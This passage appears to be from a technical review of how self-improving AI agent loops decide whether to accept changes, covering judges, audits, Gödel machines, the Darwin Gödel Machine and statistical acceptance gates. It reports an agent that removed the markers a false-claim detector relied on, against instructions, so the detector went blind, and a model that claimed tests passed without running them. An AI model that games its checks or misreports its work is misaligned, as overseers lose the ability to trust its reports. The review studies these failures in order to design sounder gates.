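Majority voting makes the result worse here because it raises a 70% chance of being fooled to near certainty. Iyengar proves that voting lowers the best achievable precision whenever it increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. Real judges met this condition on the mathematics benchmark but not on a set of graduate-level science questions. Requiring unanimity suits a loop better because the loop can tolerate the extra rejections. In Rajput and colleagues' simulation, requiring four judges to agree cut false acceptances from 76% to 40%, but each check took four judge calls instead of one. The simulated judges had independent weaknesses, so real ones would probably gain less.

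**Executable evidence** replaces part of the judgement with checks that a program can run. Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, trained a small model on its own solutions to school mathematics problems. A program recomputed the arithmetic and looked for contradictory or impossible values, such as a negative number of people. It rejected about 34% of the solutions whose final answers were correct. After five rounds, the model's accuracy had risen from 80.5% to 91.0%, compared with 85.8% when only the answers were checked. The method takes little compute but needs known answers. The program also misses errors, because it accepts some wrong calculations and passes the arithmetic of any solution in which it finds no calculation to check.

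For software, a gate can require the judge to support each objection with an input on which the candidate fails, and then run the candidate on that input to check. This prevents false rejections. To prevent false acceptances, the gate also needs evidence in the candidate's favour, such as a test of the new behaviour that the old version fails and the candidate passes.

**Sampled human audits** reveal an error rate that the judge's verdicts don't show, but they stop wrong candidates from getting through only if someone acts on the results. In Rajput and colleagues' loop, checking 50 delivered answers would have turned up about seven errors even in the best round, and the chance of finding none would have been about 1 in 2,000. Each such audit takes 50 reviews, however many answers the loop delivers. Feeding audit results back into training helped much less. In the simulation, auditing 40%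 of all answers lowered the final error only from 25% to 22%, because most audits fell on answers that the judge had handled correctly. Audits are therefore most useful for deciding when to stop the loop. The builder should choose the error rate that triggers a stop before running the first audit, and should repeat the audit whenever the proposer changes.

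## Letting the loop rewrite the system that proposes the changes

An audit measures how often a gate errs on changes from one particular proposer. When a loop rewrites its own proposer, each promotion replaces that proposer, and the previous audit starts to go out of date.

The state in such a loop is an agent, which consists of a language model and the code around it. That code contains the model's instructions, the tools it can call and the routine that decides when to try again. The loops described here mostly change the code, not the model. A new agent is useful only if it behaves differently from the old one, so the gate has no reference behavior to check against and must test whether the new agent is better.

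*The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* (2026), a survey, separates systems that improve their parts by a fixed procedure from systems that also rewrite the procedure. The survey counts evaluating candidates and choosing which to adopt as part of the procedure, so a system that can rewrite all of it can rewrite its own gate.

### Proof before every rewrite

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself if it first proves that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with one routine that acts in the world and another that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, its own initial code, the rewards and costs of its actions, and whatever its designers know about the environment. Its *utility* is the expected total reward over the rest of its lifetime.

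The proof searcher generates programs and attempted proofs about them until it proves that running one of the programs now gives higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is. The machine then runs that program, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher. The searcher can add only axioms and valid inferences to a proof, so the gate is sound as long as the axioms are true.

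A proof that a rewrite is better than "leaving the code as it is" has to account for the rewrites the machine would find later if it kept the old code. Suppose the machine has 1,000 seconds left, finishes a task every 10 seconds and earns one point per task. A rewrite that halves the time per task would earn 200 points instead of 100. But if the old code would find another rewrite 100 seconds from now that cuts the time per task to 2 seconds, keeping the old code would earn 460. The machine should therefore wait, unless the new code would also find that rewrite. Because the proof covers these later discoveries, every rewrite the machine makes is the best available, given its axioms and its initial way of searching.

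Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore any improvement whose benefit it cannot prove. Gödel showed that every consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and limits on time and memory keep the machine from finding many proofs that do exist.

Current agents fail at an earlier point, because nobody can write the axioms. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that a testing tool tuned for one setup may confuse an agent in another. Proving that an agent would improve by giving itself such a tool would require axioms that predict how a model with billions of parameters will respond to it and what future users will ask for. Contracts like SEVerA's make it possible to prove that an agent obeys certain rules, but an agent can obey them all and still become worse at its job.

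### Benchmark scores in place of proof

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps the self-rewriting and replaces the proof with test results. Zhang and colleagues started from a simple coding agent with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. The language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in most of the experiments, never changed. Each of 80 iterations went as follows:

1. The loop picks a parent from an archive of agents. High scores and few offspring raise an agent's chance of selection, but every agent has some chance.
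2. The parent studies the logs of its own attempts at benchmark tasks, proposes one new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The new agent attempts ten tasks. If it does not compile or can no longer edit code, the loop discards it.
4. Otherwise it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. On SWE-bench, it then attempts 50 more tasks, and the most promising agents attempt 200 in all.

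The only gate, in step 3, is weak because it checks little more than whether the agent can still program. Scores affect how often the loop builds on an agent, not whether it keeps the agent. Keeping lower-scoring agents helped, because the best SWE-bench agent came from a lineage in which scores twice fell from one generation to the next. When the researchers kept only the latest working agent, one bad edit made later improvements harder. When the original agent wrote all the changes, progress soon slowed, which suggests that the evolved agents were better at improving agents.

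The best agents could replace a single passage in a file instead of rewriting the whole file, and could attempt a task several times and choose among the attempts. The second benchmark, Polyglot, contains exercises in several programming languages.

| Test | First agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
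| Polyglot, the 50 tasks that the loop used | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

Choosing the highest-scoring agent out of many overstates how good it is. If 80 agents all had a true success rate of 20%, the best scorer on 60 tasks would typically solve about 33% of them by luck. The main gain on SWE-bench is too large to be explained by luck, but the Polyglot gain was nearly a third smaller on the full benchmark than on the 50 tasks the loop used. The last two rows are the fairest test because the loop never used the benchmark in either row. One of these gains is large, but the other is small and could be noise.

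SWE-bench also passes many patches that maintainers would reject, so an agent that got better at writing such patches would count as an improvement here.

### The agent that removed the markers

Zhang and colleagues also used the loop to reduce false claims. When its input was very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without calling the tool. In one log, it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none.

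The researchers' detector relied on markers that the agent's code added to the record whenever it really called a tool. When the model imitated a tool call, it also wrote the markers, so finding them in the model's own text revealed a false claim. The maximum score of 2 required genuine tool use throughout and no detected false claims.

Over 150 iterations, one agent reached 1.67 by legitimate means. Another reached 2.0 after two edits. It had replaced the lines that wrote the markers with what a code comment called a "structured format", despite an instruction not to change the markers. The detector then found nothing, although the model still made false claims.

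The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agent, and found that agents gamed the check more often when they could see it. But hiding the code was not enough, because the detector relied on evidence that the agent's own code produced. The sandbox that runs the tools could have kept the record instead. The gate could then compare the agent's claims with a list of the commands that ran, and edits to the agent could not change that list.

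### Accepting an edit at a stated confidence

Successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine have changed how the loop chooses parents and how much it may rewrite. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by the productivity of an agent's whole line of descendants, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). Hyperagents, which *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) places in the same lineage, also makes the procedure for modifying agents editable. There is still little evidence that evolved improvers are better. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, notes that AIDE², which improves research agents, achieved gains on held-out tasks, but that it is still unclear whether its improver beats a strong baseline.

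*PACE* (2026) criticises such systems for adopting an edit whenever its measured score is higher, without allowing for chance. Several recent gates do allow for it. *SAGE* (2026) compares the old and new agents task by task and ignores tasks that both solve or both fail. Suppose that on 50 tasks the new agent solves 12 that the old one failed and fails 5 that the old one solved. Its score rises by 14 percentage points. But if each of those 17 tasks were a coin toss, the new agent would win at least 12 about 7% of the time, so a gate with a 5% limit would reject the edit. With 13 wins and 4 losses, the probability is about 2.5% and the edit passes. *SAGE* can also give losses extra weight, and it limits the share of tasks that an edit may break.

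A loop can save computing by stopping a test once the evidence is clear, but ordinary tests become unreliable if the loop can stop when the results happen to look good. *PACE* uses a test that stays valid under early stopping and works like a series of bets. An imaginary bettor starts with one unit of money and, whenever exactly one of the two agents solves a task, stakes half of the current total on the new agent at even odds. If the new agent is no better than the old one, the bets make no profit on average, and the chance of ever holding 20 units is at most 1 in 20. Eight straight wins turn one unit into 25.6, which is above 20, so the gate could accept the edit without running more tasks.

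Limiting the risk of accepting a useless edit on each attempt does not protect a long run. If 80 useless edits each had an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be 98%. *SGM* (Statistical Gödel Machine, 2025) limits the risk for the whole run and divides it among all attempts, including those that fail. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) allows unlimited edits by giving later ones ever smaller shares of the risk. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) also controls errors across rounds, and reports higher final scores than *SGM* or *PACE*.

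Lu gives a rule that shows what such guarantees cost. Test both agents on *m* fresh tasks, and accept the new one only if its average gain exceeds

τ + b + √(2 ln(1/δ) / m).

Here τ is the gain the builder requires, b allows for differences between the tests and real use, and δ is this attempt's share of the total risk. Suppose τ and b are zero and 80 attempts share a 5% risk equally. With 200 tasks, an edit must raise the success rate by more than 27 points, almost as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine gained on SWE-bench in its whole run. Accepting a measured gain of just over 5 points would take about 5,900 fresh tasks per attempt. Tests like *SAGE*'s can need fewer when the two agents agree on most tasks, but confirming small improvements to an agent still takes many tasks.

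Reusing a hidden test takes less work than making a new one, but it breaks the guarantee. In one of Lu's examples, the test is a single task chosen at random, and each candidate can solve only one task, different from the others'. With 100 tasks and 100 candidates, each candidate has a 1% chance of passing, but if the loop tries them all, one is certain to pass. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) makes reuse safe by capping the complexity of what the loop may produce, so that one error bound covers every permitted version. It is hard to see how to set such a cap for an agent that can write arbitrary code.

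### A candidate that defeats any automatic gate

Statistical tests leave some chance of error. *The Self-Improvement Problem* proves that if agents may run any program for any length of time, no automatic gate can be both sound (accepting only candidates that are better than the current agent) and complete (accepting all such candidates).

Let an agent's true score be 1 if it answers "yes" to one fixed question, and 0 if it answers anything else or never stops. The gate is a program that reads the code of both the current agent and the candidate, and always finishes with "accept" or "reject".

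1. Let the current agent answer "no", so its score is 0.
2. Build a candidate that contains a copy of the gate. When someone asks it the question, it runs the gate on the current agent's code and its own.
3. If the gate's verdict is "accept", the candidate answers "no". If the verdict is "reject", it answers "yes".
4. Suppose the gate accepts this candidate. The candidate then answers "no" and scores 0, which is no improvement, so the gate is not sound.
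5. Suppose the gate rejects it. The candidate then answers "yes" and scores 1, which is an improvement, so the gate is not complete.

The gate always finishes, so one of these cases must occur. Step 2 requires the candidate to have access to its own code. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists, and programmers use the same idea to write programs that print their own source code.

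The argument extends beyond the artificial question to any score that depends only on the agent's behaviour, as long as some behaviours score higher than others. A gate that picks one improvement from a list, instead of judging every candidate, can fail in the same way.

Making the gate random does not help. If a random gate gave the right verdict at least two-thirds of the time on every candidate, an ordinary program could try all its possible coin tosses and return the more common verdict. That program would be a sound and complete gate, which the proof rules out. The troublesome candidate still exists if the gate is hidden, though it is harder to build.

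### Time limits and a falling true score

*The Self-Improvement Problem* also shows that a weaker form of the guarantee holds if the gate has limits. The gate considers a fixed number of proposals, allows a fixed time to generate each one, and runs each candidate for a fixed number of steps. It returns the first candidate that scores higher than the current agent within the step limit. The candidate from the proof can't exploit this gate. To get the gate's verdict, it would have to run the gate, which would in turn run the candidate. Each run of the candidate would have to include another complete run of it, so the candidate reaches the step limit without finishing and scores 0.

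The guarantee now covers only the *bounded score*, which counts a correct answer that arrives late as a failure. Consider six tasks and four successive versions of an agent:

| Version | Correct within the limit | Correct but too late | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After edit 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After edit 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
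| After edit 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each edit speeds up one slow answer but makes the agent give up on another task. No version tries to deceive the gate, but the gate measures a gain each time and accepts all three edits. The agent ends up solving half as many tasks as it did at the start.

More testing under the same limit would not reveal the problem. Each edit has a measured gain of one-sixth but a true gain of minus one-sixth, so the allowance b in Lu's rule would have to be at least one-third, the difference between the two. Knowing that difference requires information from outside the test.

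An occasional test with a time limit long enough for the slow answers would reveal the decline. The builder should compare the result with those of both the original agent and the previous version. It is still unknown how fast the true score could fall if the proposer adapted to the schedule of long tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine also has a strict time limit on each run, so the same drift could occur there, although Zhang and colleagues report no sign of it.

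### What the theorems leave possible

The impossibility proof rules out a single gate that correctly judges every candidate from every proposer. A gate for a restricted kind of edit may still be both sound and complete. The proof also does not imply that agents cannot improve themselves, or that any existing system is broken.

A gate can also remain sound if the builder gives up completeness. It can accept only candidates that come with a proof that they are better, as the Gödel machine does, but it will then miss infinitely many real improvements. A computer could eventually list every improvement that has a proof in a given system by generating all possible proofs one after another. It could not list every real improvement, because some depend on the current agent running forever, which no amount of running it can confirm. Some real improvements therefore have no proof in the system.

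The candidate in the proof must also respond to the gate's verdict. A proposer that gets no feedback from the gate and cannot predict its verdict cannot build such a candidate deliberately, but it also cannot learn from its failures.

The theorem covers only computer programs, so it does not apply to human reviewers. This does not make them reliable, but they can supply information that the loop lacks. Lu describes a task with two possible goals, where no single answer can satisfy both. If only a person knows which goal applies, an agent that must never be wrong has to ask that person or give no answer.

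### A fixed gate and reversible edits

Lu distinguishes edits that help an agent find acceptable solutions from edits that change which solutions are acceptable. He illustrates this with small programs that combine eight yes-or-no inputs through seven operators, each of which can be AND, OR or XOR. Permission to change four operators allows 81 programs, and permission to change all seven allows 2,187. With full permission, blind search needed an average of 1,094 checks to find the right program, while a search that used counterexamples needed about 10. Both searches could find all 2,187 programs, so using counterexamples reduced the number of checks, but only the wider permission changed which programs the checker would accept.

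A loop can let an agent change its own search methods without weakening a sound checker of the agent's outputs, but changes to the checker or the permissions need a new justification. Lu requires a fixed *envelope*, in which every version of the agent faces the same admission rule, checking procedure and resource limits. Someone still has to show that the checks are sound for every version the rule admits, and checking the format of an edit does not show this.

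Soni's release gates, published in July 2026, apply a similar principle to a working system. A candidate must show a strict gain on verified answers and pass adversarial tests, some of which must be new. The model's stated confidence does not count. The improver cannot edit the acceptance criteria, and any adopted change must be reversible in one step. An edit to the policy rules must also come with a prediction of its effect on past cases, and the system rejects the edit if the prediction is wrong.

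| Requirement | Lu | Soni |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting the gate | Same admission rule, checks and limits for every version | Improver cannot edit the acceptance criteria |
| Evidence of a gain | Must exceed margins for chance and for differences from real use | Any strict gain on verified answers |
| Errors over a whole run | Total risk shared among all attempts | No stated limit |
| Undoing an edit | No stated requirement | One step |
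| Human involvement | Supplies the goal if no other source can | Approves any loosening of the policy rules |

Soni checked the gate's decision logic in all 72 situations that arise in a simplified model and found no violation, but this check does not cover the language model or the full program. In a single run with a real language model, which Soni graded with his own tests, the loop raised accuracy on held-out questions from 20% to 70%. The gate rejected one candidate that only made the language model more confident and another that made it less accurate.

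The two sets of conditions work well together. A strict gain can be luck, and Lu's margins reduce that risk. If a harmful edit still gets through, Soni's rule lets the builder undo it quickly. However, restoring the old code does not undo what the agent did in the meantime. Someone also has to check the edits the faulty version proposed, the files it changed and any messages it sent. Reversal is much more effective if new versions spend a trial period in a sandbox, where their actions have no outside effects.
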